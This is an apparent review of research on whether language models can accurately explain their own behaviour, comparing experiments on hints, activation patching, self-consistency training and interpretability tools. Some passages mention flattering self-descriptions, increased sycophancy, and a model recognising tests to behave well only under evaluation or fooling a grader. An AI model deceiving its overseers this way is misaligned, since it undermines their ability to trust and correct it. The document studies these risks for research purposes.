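On the hint task, Qwen and Llama each explain themselves better than they explain the other. Qwen scores 83.4 on itself and 56.7 on Llama, and Llama scores 63.8 on itself and 58.1 on Qwen. Li and colleagues base their argument for privileged access on this pattern. They recognize that Qwen might beat Llama at explaining Qwen because it is a better learner, and their introduction states that Qwen outperforms Llama across the board.

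That comparison is weak by itself, because one target may be easier to explain than the other. Qwen almost always follows hints, which would make it an easy target for any explainer. But the results support the paper's hypothesis more than its introduction implies. With Llama as the target, Llama beats Qwen by 7.1 points on hints and 6.9 on patching, so Qwen is not the better explainer of both models.

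All four pairings can be combined to separate the effects. Suppose that an explainer's score is the sum of its general skill, the ease of the target, and a bonus $b$ for explaining itself. Adding the two self-explanation scores and subtracting the two cross-explanation scores cancels skill and ease, and leaves twice the bonus:

$$b_{\text{hints}} = \frac{(83.4 + 63.8) - (58.1 + 56.7)}{2} = 16.2$$

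The same calculation for patching gives 8.4. Qwen's general skill adds 9.1 points more than Llama's on hints and 1.5 more on patching, so skill explains only part of Qwen's 25-point lead on its own hints. These effects may not simply add, since a strong explainer could gain more than a weak one from an easy target, and two models are too few to check. Even so, general skill can't explain why Llama, the weaker explainer, does better than Qwen when Llama is the target.

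The advantage may not appear in other experiments. *Would this change your answer?* compared the same two models on a wider range of prompt changes and found no advantage.

### Explaining a former self

The target model stays fixed while its copy trains, so the copy ends up explaining the original model, which can differ a great deal from the trained copy. *Introspective Coupling* trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how hints affect its answers, without constraining the answers themselves. During training, the share of questions on which it gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, fell to about 54%. It then explained the original model better than it explained itself. For example, if the original Qwen switches from A to B when it sees the hint but the trained copy sticks with A, the copy may still report that the hint changes the answer, which is true of the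 original but not of the copy.

Almost all of the drift was in the answers given with the hint, and most of it happened in the first 1,000 training steps. An explanation of Qwen's hint behaviour depends mostly on the answers without the hint, which hardly changed, so the copy could keep its advantage over Llama while its own response to hints changed. Li's team did not measure how far their explainers drifted, on hints or on patching, so the size of the mismatch in their experiments is unknown.

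The mismatch does no harm in some uses. A developer could keep the original model to answer questions and use the trained copy to explain its answers, with the benefit that the copy started from the same weights. But if a single model both answers users and explains its answers, its explanations have to be true of the model as it is now. Li and colleagues suggest requiring the target and the explainer to be the same model throughout training. They also suggest reversing the procedure and training a model's behaviour to match its explanations, so that a model that claimed to ignore hints would learn to ignore them.

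## Do trained explanations keep up when the model's behaviour changes?

A model trained to explain itself can end up describing how it used to behave, but its explanations sometimes keep up when its behaviour changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Carl Guo, Belinda Li and two colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour while discouraging that behaviour from changing. Where it changed anyway, the model's explanations usually matched the new behaviour, which the training data did not describe. So far the effect has appeared only on narrow tasks, and the researchers only partly understand when it occurs.

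### Stale labels

In her essay, Li lists three ways to deal with outdated labels. Researchers can recompute them throughout training, recompute them every so often, or keep the old ones and hope the model doesn't change much. Recomputing is slow because each label for a hint question takes at least two runs of the model.

New labels may not solve the problem either, because training a model on them can change the behaviour they describe. Blandfort and Pawar describe this fixed-point problem in *Strangers to Themselves*. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the statements it sees, and researchers fine-tune it to report 60%. If the fine-tuning also lowers its agreement rate to 50%, the report is out of date. They could instead fine-tune the original model to report 50%, but this might leave it agreeing 53% of the time. The report is right only if the trained model behaves exactly as its training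 data describe.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of such training on several models. Gemma-4-31B came close to a fixed point because its behaviour barely changed, by 0.051 on their measure of how readily a model agrees. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed by 0.269, and its reports partly described how it behaved before training.

Labels computed before training may be good enough when training changes the model only slightly. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* trained models with small LoRA updates, rewarding them for correct answers about their own behaviour. It found no significant difference between labels computed once at the start and labels recomputed periodically during training.

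### Old labels with a penalty on drift

Guo and colleagues kept the old labels but penalised the model for changing its behaviour. They trained a separate model for each of three tasks. In every task, the model had to describe how its answer would change if one part of the prompt were removed.

The hint task is built from 14,042 MMLU questions. In another task, the model judges a story from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The part that can be removed is a system prompt, an instruction before the conversation that tells the model to judge the person in a Reddit post. Without it, the story reads like the user's own, so a model that flatters users may give a kinder verdict.

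The last task is about refusals. The model receives a harmless or harmful request and a system prompt describing the user, who might be a sex-education teacher or work for a children's homework programme. Another language model decides whether the reply is a refusal.

Training minimises

$$-\log p_M(e \mid q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over examples. $M$ is the model in training and $M_0$ is the original. The first part makes $M$ more likely to give the explanation $e$ that was true of $M_0$. The second part, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$, and it is zero when they match. For example, if the original gives A 70% and B 30%, the penalty is about 0.08 for a model that gives each 50%, and about 1.03 for one that gives A 10% and B 90%. The number $\lambda$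 sets the weight of the penalty and equals 1 in the main experiments.

The penalty limits drift but doesn't prevent it. On about a fifth of the hint questions, the trained Qwen's answers differed from the original's, either with the hint or without it. Suppose one of these questions comes with the line "Hint: A":

| Model | Answer with the hint | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
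| Original Qwen | A | B | The answer would change to B |
| Trained Qwen | B | B | The answer would stay B |

If the trained Qwen replies that its answer would stay B, it has correctly described its present behaviour but not the original model's behaviour, which supplied its training labels. The researchers score each reply against both. *Self* is the share of replies that match the trained model's present behaviour, and *Orig* is the share that match the original's. The two models usually have the same correct explanation, so any gap between the scores comes from questions where their correct explanations differ. The test questions were not in the training data.

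Where the two explanations differed, the trained model's reply matched its present behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on Reddit verdicts and 63% on refusals. Across the whole hint task, the Self score was 88% and the Orig score was 78.5%. The Self score was also higher on this task for four other models, the largest being Qwen3-32B.

Refusals are harder to predict than multiple-choice answers because a refusal is a property of a whole written reply, not a single letter. Binder and colleagues' models also struggled to predict properties of whole responses.

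When nothing constrained its answers, the model explained the original model better than itself. A very light penalty was enough to reverse this, with Self higher than Orig whenever $\lambda$ was about 0.005 or more.

### Is the new behaviour just easier to explain?

A model's Self score could also rise if its behaviour became simpler. If it came to ignore every hint, for instance, it could always reply that its answer would stay the same and be correct. But the trained Qwen still changed its answer on many questions, and it was accurate both on those questions and on the ones where its answer stayed the same.

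Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was easier for any explainer to learn by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, the same rate at which the drifted model explained the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The drifted model scored 88% on its own behaviour without training on labels for it.

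This comparison is demanding because the fresh copy started with the same weights as the drifted model and learned from the right labels. An outside model such as Llama has neither advantage when it learns to explain Qwen from old labels. The fresh copy's own behaviour also drifted a little, and its explanations matched that behaviour better than the behaviour it had learned to explain. The predictions of Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models showed a similar pattern.

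A likely reason is that the trained model produces each explanation partly by working out its own answer, as in the self-simulation account. The training labels would then teach it the form of the reply, while much of the content would come from its current behaviour.

### How accurate the labels have to be

Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay roughly true of the model throughout training. To test this, they recomputed the labels at every step from the model's current behaviour and replaced a chosen share with random wrong ones. Self was higher than Orig when at least 70% of the labels were true, but both scores collapsed at 60% or less.

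In all of these runs the model matched the original's behaviour on only about half of the questions, so it does not need to stay close to the original if the labels describe the current model. This also helps explain the effect of the drift penalty. When the labels come from the original, the penalty keeps them from going too far out of date.

The 70% figure doesn't always hold. Another experiment replaced Qwen's labels with labels from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original Qwen's. Even when all the labels came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of the original Qwen or Llama.

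By the 70% rule, this shouldn't have worked. Qwen's behaviour matched Llama's on about 55% of questions, so probably only a little over half of the labels were true of Qwen. But Llama's labels were sensible even when they were wrong about Qwen, whereas the errors in the other test were random. That test also used five times the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. At the usual rate, even many wrong labels did little harm to the explanations.

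Using another model's labels could save researchers from collecting a new set each time, but it reduced accuracy, with the Self score falling from 88% with Qwen's labels to 69% with Llama's.

Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from the behaviour in its labels, which should have weakened the effect, yet the gap between Self and Orig grew. Both scores fell, but Orig fell faster, so a wide gap doesn't show that the explanations are good.

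The gap also depended on the LoRA's rank, which sets how many separate directions of change the LoRA can make. The gap was absent or slightly negative up to rank 80 and appeared at rank 96 and above. All the LoRA models drifted less than the fully fine-tuned one, so limited drift alone doesn't produce the gap.

Guo and colleagues present the learning-rate result as counter-evidence and call it an open problem. Their conference abstract for *Introspective Coupling* is less cautious and says the effect occurs "only when" the labels stay sufficiently similar to the model's behaviour.

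### Behaviour that the labels never covered

Most of the training a model goes through during development has nothing to do with explanations. Guo and colleagues tested whether a model could explain behaviour it had picked up from other training. They wrote nonsense multiple-choice questions, such as which microphase label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". Because the terms are invented, the model can't know the answers beforehand.

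Qwen was trained to answer some of these invented questions while it learned to explain its behaviour on ordinary hint questions, but it received no explanations for the invented ones. It then correctly explained how a hint affected its answers to the invented questions it had trained on 90.5% of the time. On new invented questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations, its explanations were correct 79.8% of the time.

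The 90.5% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison model had no way to know the answers. It was a Qwen that had learned to explain hints but had never seen an invented question, and it performed at chance. A fairer comparison would use another model that had also learned the answers, and that model might have predicted the trained model quite well.

The new questions are a better test because nothing in the training data gives the model's answers to them. The model almost always follows the hint on these questions, so the main difficulty is stating which letter it would have picked without the hint. That letter is close to arbitrary, but the model usually got it right. It seems to have computed its own answer while generating the explanation.

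More realistic changes gave similar results. The researchers mixed explanation training on hints with either real conversations between users and chatbots or replies rewritten to be warmer, a change known to increase sycophancy. They mixed explanation training on refusals with either general web text or blunt refusals of harmful requests. All four mixtures changed the model's behaviour despite the penalty, and each time its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old. The model also explained itself better than a model trained without the extra material could explain it.

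A developer could use trained explanations to look for side effects of training, by asking the model whether it now gives in to users more often. The losses in other abilities were mostly small, but the score of the model trained on refusals and web text fell from 87.3% to 82.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Explanation training also needs examples of varied behaviour. Qwen refused nearly all the most harmful requests whatever the system prompt, so examples in which removing the prompt led to a refusal were extremely rare, and the explainer never learned to report that outcome. This is a problem for safety because a model might have a dangerous habit that shows up only in rare cases, and the training data might contain too few of them to teach the model to report it.

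### Do answering and explaining share a mechanism?

If a model explains its answer by working it out again, changing the activations behind the answer should also change the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. The request for an explanation repeats the whole question, so they could patch the same tokens when the model answered and when it explained.

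At each layer and token, they copied an activation from one question (the donor) into the run on the other (the recipient). They measured the effect using the model's *logits*, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}{\ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the logit is 2 in the recipient run, 6 in the donor run and 5 after patching, the effect is 3/4, because the patch moved the logit three quarters of the way to the donor's. The researchers calculated this effect separately for the answer and for the part of the explanation that predicts whether the answer would change.

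Patches that had a large effect on the answer also tended to have a large effect on the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and tokens. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the drift penalty and 0.20 in the original Qwen. The low correlation in the original Qwen suggests that the 0.89 isn't simply a result of the two prompts sharing most of their text.

The explanation also has to state the answer *without* the hint, and the evidence for this part is weaker. When the researchers repeated the test with this answer, patching from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't had correlated effects on the answer and the explanation. Patching in the opposite direction showed no such correlation, and the researchers can't explain why. The effects were also smaller, at most about 0.2 compared with 0.4 in the main test. Some of this may be noise,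 because the patched tokens differed between the two prompts.

These tests show that the activations behind an answer also affect the explanation. They don't test whether changing what a model says about itself would change what it does. In the experiment with Llama's labels, Qwen learned from explanations of Llama's behaviour without starting to behave like Llama, which suggests that such a change might not affect behaviour. But the drift penalty was holding Qwen's behaviour in place, so this was not a fair test.

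### Training behaviour to match explanations

Researchers can also try to make a model's explanations influence its behaviour, as Li and colleagues suggested. In her essay, Li argues that a model whose behaviour follows its explanations would be easier to predict and control.

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz built this kind of influence into a much simpler system in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022). Their agent, which is not a language model, moves around a simulated building with a duck in each of its four outer rooms. The ducks look identical but have invented names such as "dax" and "plork", which the agent can see only from inside the room. It earns a reward for touching the duck it has been told to find, then starts again with a new instruction. The names occasionally swap places, so the agent does best if it remembers where they are and updates that memory. A *decoder*, another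 part of the network, reads the agent's memory and reports which room each duck is in according to that memory.

A report like this can be accurate without influencing the agent, so Roy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A report has *correlational* faithfulness if the agent goes to the room given in the report, and *causal* faithfulness if editing the report changes which room the agent goes to. An ordinary decoder can't have causal faithfulness, because the agent never uses its output. Feeding the report back to the agent barely helped, since the agent's memory already held the same information and the agent could ignore the report.

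During training, the researchers sometimes reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode but left it the latest report, so it had to rely on the report to find the duck. When they later gave the agent a report that placed the duck in a random room, it went to that room much more often than agents without this training. The effect was strongest when training rewarded the agent for finding ducks after a reset, and weaker when the reports were sentences instead of a fixed code.

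The method worked, but in a favourable setting. Accurate reports were also the most useful ones for earning rewards, which may not be true of other tasks. The researchers also had to reset the agent's memory whenever they edited a report, so the report had to contain everything the agent needed. A language model's explanation of a medical diagnosis would leave out most of what the model had used.

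For language models, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training for *self-consistency*, which means judging a model's outputs in relation to one another as well as one at a time. Their group includes all four researchers behind the coupling experiments. One version of their objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big]$$

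where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective and $\phi$ scores a set of prompts $x_{1:n}$ and outputs $y_{1:n}$. The score can be 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they aren't. If a model says that a user's suggestion would not change its diagnosis, and then changes the diagnosis when the user makes one, it scores −1.

Training could fix this by changing what the model says, which Pres and colleagues call *self-description*, or by changing what it does, which they call *self-alignment*. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers can choose one by holding either the explanations or the behaviour fixed during an update, much as Guo and colleagues used a penalty to hold behaviour roughly in place while the explanations changed.

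In the established form of self-alignment, a model grades its own summaries, and training makes the ones with high grades more likely. Pres and colleagues suggest extending this to what models say about their own character. Models often describe themselves as better behaved than they are, so developers could train them to live up to the description. *Strangers to Themselves* offers some evidence that these descriptions are flattering. Given a description of a situation and asked how often they would behave harmfully in it, models gave rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The self-reports are therefore poor evidence of behaviour, but they might still be useful as a standard to train towards.

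Pres and colleagues argue from existing work and report no new experiments. They acknowledge that a model could score well on consistency by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, which is one reason to keep the ordinary objective. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still behave badly, for example by following users' suggestions and saying that it does. They cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training made test models more sycophantic.

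They also consider a risk that could arise if the training succeeds. Strong pressure to be consistent across many situations might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, including how developers train and test it. A model with bad goals could use this knowledge to recognise tests and behave well during them. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might simply report an intention to deceive. That would require the training to still work in a model with something to hide, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether explanations would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive.

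## Why do some studies find a self-advantage and others none?

The studies disagree partly because they set different tasks. A trained model tends to explain itself better than an outside model does when the correct reply depends on a short answer that the trained model can work out by answering the question itself. The advantage tends to disappear when the reply depends on a long piece of writing, or when the outside model closely resembles the model being explained. This account fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

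The sharpest conflict is between two studies of the same pair of equally sized models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues found that each model predicted the effect of a hint on its own answers better than the other model did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues trained both models to predict the effects of many other changes to a prompt, and found that neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did.

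### Finding causes in real conversations

Karvonen's team wanted to explain what models do in ordinary use, where nobody has planted a hint. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which one AI model investigates another. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and an investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looks through the replies for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. The investigator then edits the prompt, collects new replies and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. After 5 to 15 such experiments, it writes an explanation, which a separate judge checks against the results.

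In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained an animation script containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

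Gemma still made the mistake about 93% of the time when it was given the function without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script was not responsible. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs really did reduced the rate only to 73%. With the names "upper" and "lower" the rate was 57%, and with "multiplier" and "offset" it was about 10%. The original names had apparently led Gemma to expect a range between two bounds, although it did the arithmetic correctly.

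The researchers use the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, not the written explanations, because a language model wrote those and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims that an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if by at most 15, and they discard the rest. The false claims aren't obviously wrong, because they are about edits that the investigator thought worth trying.

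### Training on the results

The researchers then trained target models to judge these claims. Each model receives one of its own conversations, a description of the behaviour and how often it occurs, and a proposed edit, then answers yes or no. For Qwen3-8B, Opus ran the 28,330 investigations, which cost about $26,000. Any improvement might then come from copying Opus's knowledge, so the researchers also had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, investigate itself.

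Earlier training on hints had transferred only to similar tasks, such as hints in a different format. Karvonen's team tested whether their training transferred to hints in general, which it had not targeted. One test used Reddit posts about personal conflicts, where the user adds an opinion on who was in the wrong. The other used MMLU questions with a suggested answer. In both, the model had given the answer that the user or the hint favoured, and it had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. It would in half of the cases. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the error rates in the paper's appendix. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations but had no training on either target, is included for comparison.

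| Target | Predictor | Reddit opinions | MMLU hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 86.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 55.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 64.5% | 79.5% |

The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted in nearly every case that removing the hint would change its answer, so it scored no better than guessing. Training taught it to tell when the answer would change. The larger model predicted too few changes, and even after training it identified only 11% of the cases in which a Reddit opinion had changed its verdict. Its accuracy understates what it learned, because it ranked the cases better than its few positive predictions suggest. The MMLU test also favours Opus, because the hinted answer is more likely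 to be correct when removing the hint makes no difference, so a strong model can use its own knowledge of the exam.

The training also transferred to new investigations, including conversations produced by an automated testing tool instead of real users. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's score on every set.

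Training the models to write explanations worked less well. They were trained on the investigators' reports, which list causes and the experiments that support them. When asked afterward why it had given a hinted answer, Qwen3.5-397B correctly attributed the answer to the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. It learned to attribute its answer to the user's opinion in over 80% of the Reddit cases, whether or not the opinion had mattered, so it seems to have picked up a habit rather than learned what caused its answers.

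The researchers also gave the explanations to other models and asked them to judge claims about the target. The trained models' explanations helped weak models, but strong models did better with the conversation alone. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and the strong models were capable enough to use the details, which misled them.

### Tools that read activations

If a model could report the causes of its behaviour by consulting its internal states, a tool that reads those states might also help an outsider find the causes. Karvonen's team tested this by giving Opus 4.8 one of three tools while it judged claims about Gemma: an activation oracle it could question, a sparse autoencoder whose active features it could look up, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe any activation in ordinary text. Opus could make up to five calls per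 claim but could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

None of the tools helped. Opus scored an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a similar result, and the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. More calls, more tokens per call and a night of automated prompt improvement did not help either.

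The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. A language model checked the autoencoder's descriptions for the 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of cause for only 3. Sometimes the descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

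These tools did help in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. For example, a hidden word shows up in the activations although it never appears in the conversation. In ordinary use, the cause of a model's behaviour is usually in the prompt, so reading it from the activations adds little. In their summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They also note that the behaviours in the study are simpler than those Anthropic uses the tools for, such as a model writing code to fool a grader.

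The result is only limited evidence about self-explanation, because a model might be able to use a link between a cause and a behaviour that the study couldn't find. The link may be in the model's weights rather than its activations, or in the activations in a form that current tools can't detect.

### Two models and the same training data

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to make predictions about themselves and about each other. For each target, both predictors learned from the same 23,944 examples with the same training settings, and were then tested on 1,497 new claims about Qwen or 1,392 about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, and all four trained predictors approached or matched Opus.

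The researchers say they are unsure why Li and colleagues got a different result. One possibility is that self-advantages are fragile. Binder and colleagues, using GPT-4o and Llama 70B, had found a self-advantage for short answers but none for the influence of hints. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that performance on its tests did not carry over easily between models or tasks.

The other possibility is that the models had too little training data. A predictor may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can use any private information. This takes few examples for one kind of hint but many more for thousands of kinds of edit, so both models may still have been learning the target's general behavior when training ended.

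Another possible explanation is drift. Training changed Qwen's behaviour, so the self-trained model was partly describing the model as it was before training. The researchers repeated Qwen's training with a penalty on changes to its ordinary replies, applied to 1% of the training samples. The penalty kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged, with a KL divergence of 0.03 from the original, but didn't improve the predictions. Drift therefore does not seem to have held the self-trained model back, although the researchers did not repeat the comparison with Llama with the penalty in place.

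The penalty could still be useful to developers because it could let them add self-explanation training as a last step without changing how the model behaves for users.

### How different is the outside model?

A model may predict its own behavior better than an unrelated model does simply because the unrelated model is less similar to it. If so, a near-identical model should predict it almost as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and found no self-advantage beyond what similarity predicts.

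They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without training them. For a pair of sentences that differ by a small grammatical change, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", they measured how much more probable the model finds one than the other:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and computed a corresponding preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model can access its own probabilities, its $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should track its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ more closely than another model's.

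The outside models ranged from unrelated ones to versions of the same model that differed only in their random seed. Song and colleagues measured how similar two models were by correlating their $\Delta\text{Direct}$ scores. They then used regression to test whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than its similarity to itself would predict.

There was no such extra match on 294 sentence pairs that the models did not all judge alike. More similar models predicted each other better, but once the regression accounted for similarity, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result on four sets of 1,000 items. Two of these sets used nonsense or random words, so general knowledge of English could not make all the models agree.

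The correlations between models' answers and their own probabilities were weak, never above 0.25 on the grammar task, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. The questions were also about English, not the model, so a model that correctly said which sentence was grammatical had answered the question even if it would give the other sentence a higher probability. The result is better evidence that models don't automatically use their own probabilities in such judgements than that they couldn't learn to report them.

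Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage in models without special training, but they compared each model only with models from other families. They tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model, the observer, then predicts its verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

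$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a normalised simulatability gain (NSG) of about 36%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations were sometimes harmful. In 5% to 15% of cases, every observer made the wrong prediction after reading one.

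To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in all five families, by margins ranging from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's also mentioned low pay, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's education and lengthened their time at the company, the models gave different answers. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Claude's.

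The advantage is consistent but small. Observers without an explanation were right about 72% of the time, so a gain of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG amounts to roughly half a point to just over one point of accuracy. The outside model also had a much harder task than in the other studies. It was explaining its own answer, with no information about how the target decides, and its explanation was substituted for the target's only because the two models gave the same answer. The experiment shows that an explanation contains something specific to the model that wrote it, but an outside model with examples of the target's decisions might do as well.

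### Clues in the question

A model's success at describing itself can also come from clues in the question that anyone could read. Singh and colleagues found more such clues when they re-examined the experiments whose labels came from a model's own activations. In one version, the label depends on the main direction along which the activations vary from sentence to sentence. A simple classifier given only the words' embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. In a 2025 paper on privileged access, Song and colleagues argue that a system should count as introspecting only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation. The classifier uses far less computation than Llama, so Llama's result does not meet that standard.

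Experiments with injected concepts avoid this problem, since the prompt contains no trace of the injection. Singh and colleagues tested whether untrained models detect the injection itself or merely something odd. In some trials they injected a concept into the activations. In others they left the activations unchanged and began the prompt with lines telling the model to be obsessed with the concept. Gemma-3-27B could report only an injected thought or nothing. It reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt.

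The models still could not tell an injection from a manipulated prompt when they were given the manipulated prompt as a third option. With one wording of the task, Llama-3.1-70B attributed 40.2% of the real injections to an injection and 37.6% to the prompt. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that training could probably teach models the difference. Their result limits what a self-advantage would mean here, because an outsider who sees only the prompt is bound to lose to a model that notices something unusual, even if the model cannot tell where it came from.

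### The studies side by side

The table lists the main comparisons. "Trained" means that the researchers trained the explainer to describe or predict the target.

| Study | What the explainer predicts or describes | What it sees | Trained | Breadth of the task | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, short answers | A property of the target's answer | The prompt, without the answer | Yes | Six kinds of prompt in training and six new ones in testing | Yes, except for GPT-3.5 |
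| Binder and colleagues, hints | Whether a remark swayed the target | The conversation, with the answer | Yes | Narrow | None |
| Li and colleagues, features | What makes a feature active | The feature's vector | Yes | Narrow | Over Qwen, but not over Llama-3-8B |
| Li and colleagues, patching | The output after a patch | The text, the location and a vector | Yes | Narrow | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, hints | The answer without the hint | The question and hint, without the answer | Yes | Narrow | Yes |
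| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | The conversation, with the reply and the behaviour's usual rate | Yes | Thousands of behaviours | None |
| Song and colleagues | Which sentence or word is better | The sentences or words | No | Grammar and word prediction | None beyond similarity |
| Singh and colleagues | Labels derived from activations | The text and labelled examples | No | Narrow | No outside model, but a simple classifier did as well |
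| Mayne and colleagues | The reasons for its own answer | The question | No | Seven datasets | Yes, but small |

### Which differences could explain the pattern?

Training alone can't explain why the results differ, because Mayne and colleagues found a self-advantage without training and Karvonen's team found none even with it. The choice of models can't explain it either, since Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B appear both in studies that found an advantage and in studies that didn't.

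Similarity between the models explains part of the pattern. In Li's feature experiments, the target model had an advantage over Qwen but not over Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target. Singh and colleagues argue that this kind of advantage follows from how the models are built, since only an outside model has to translate the activations. But that argument doesn't explain the advantage on the hint task, where both models receive only text and there are no activations to translate. It doesn't explain the CHIVE result either, because Qwen and Llama have very different activations and still predicted each other as well as themselves.

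Task breadth is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't account for all the results. Song and colleagues used narrow tasks and found no advantage, while Binder and colleagues found one on kinds of prompt not seen in training. If broad tasks need more data, a gap should open as the training set grows, which can be tested. In Li's feature experiments the gap shrank instead, but there the copy of the target had a head start.

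Opus matched the trained predictors without any training on either target, which suggests instead that a capable reader can judge most of these claims from the conversation and general knowledge of how language models behave. Training may have taught Qwen and Llama to read the conversations more carefully, which both could learn equally well. There would also be no self-advantage if an edit that changes Qwen's behaviour usually changes Llama's too, because each model could then predict the other by working out what it would do itself. Running the same edits on both models would show how often this happens.

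Self-simulation is the explanation that covers the most cases. A model gains an advantage by computing its own short answer, which it can do on Li's hint task and Binder's short-answer tasks. In the randomNum case, however, Gemma would have to work out what it would write in a long explanation of a script with different names, and estimate how often it would make the same mistake, before replying yes or no. Binder's models could not predict properties of long responses even after training, and there is no reason to expect Qwen or Llama to do so here.

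The outside model also gets more help in the CHIVE test. Both predictors see the target's reply and the usual rate of the behaviour, so the outside model doesn't have to guess what the target normally does. On Li's hint task, it does worse than the target at making that guess.

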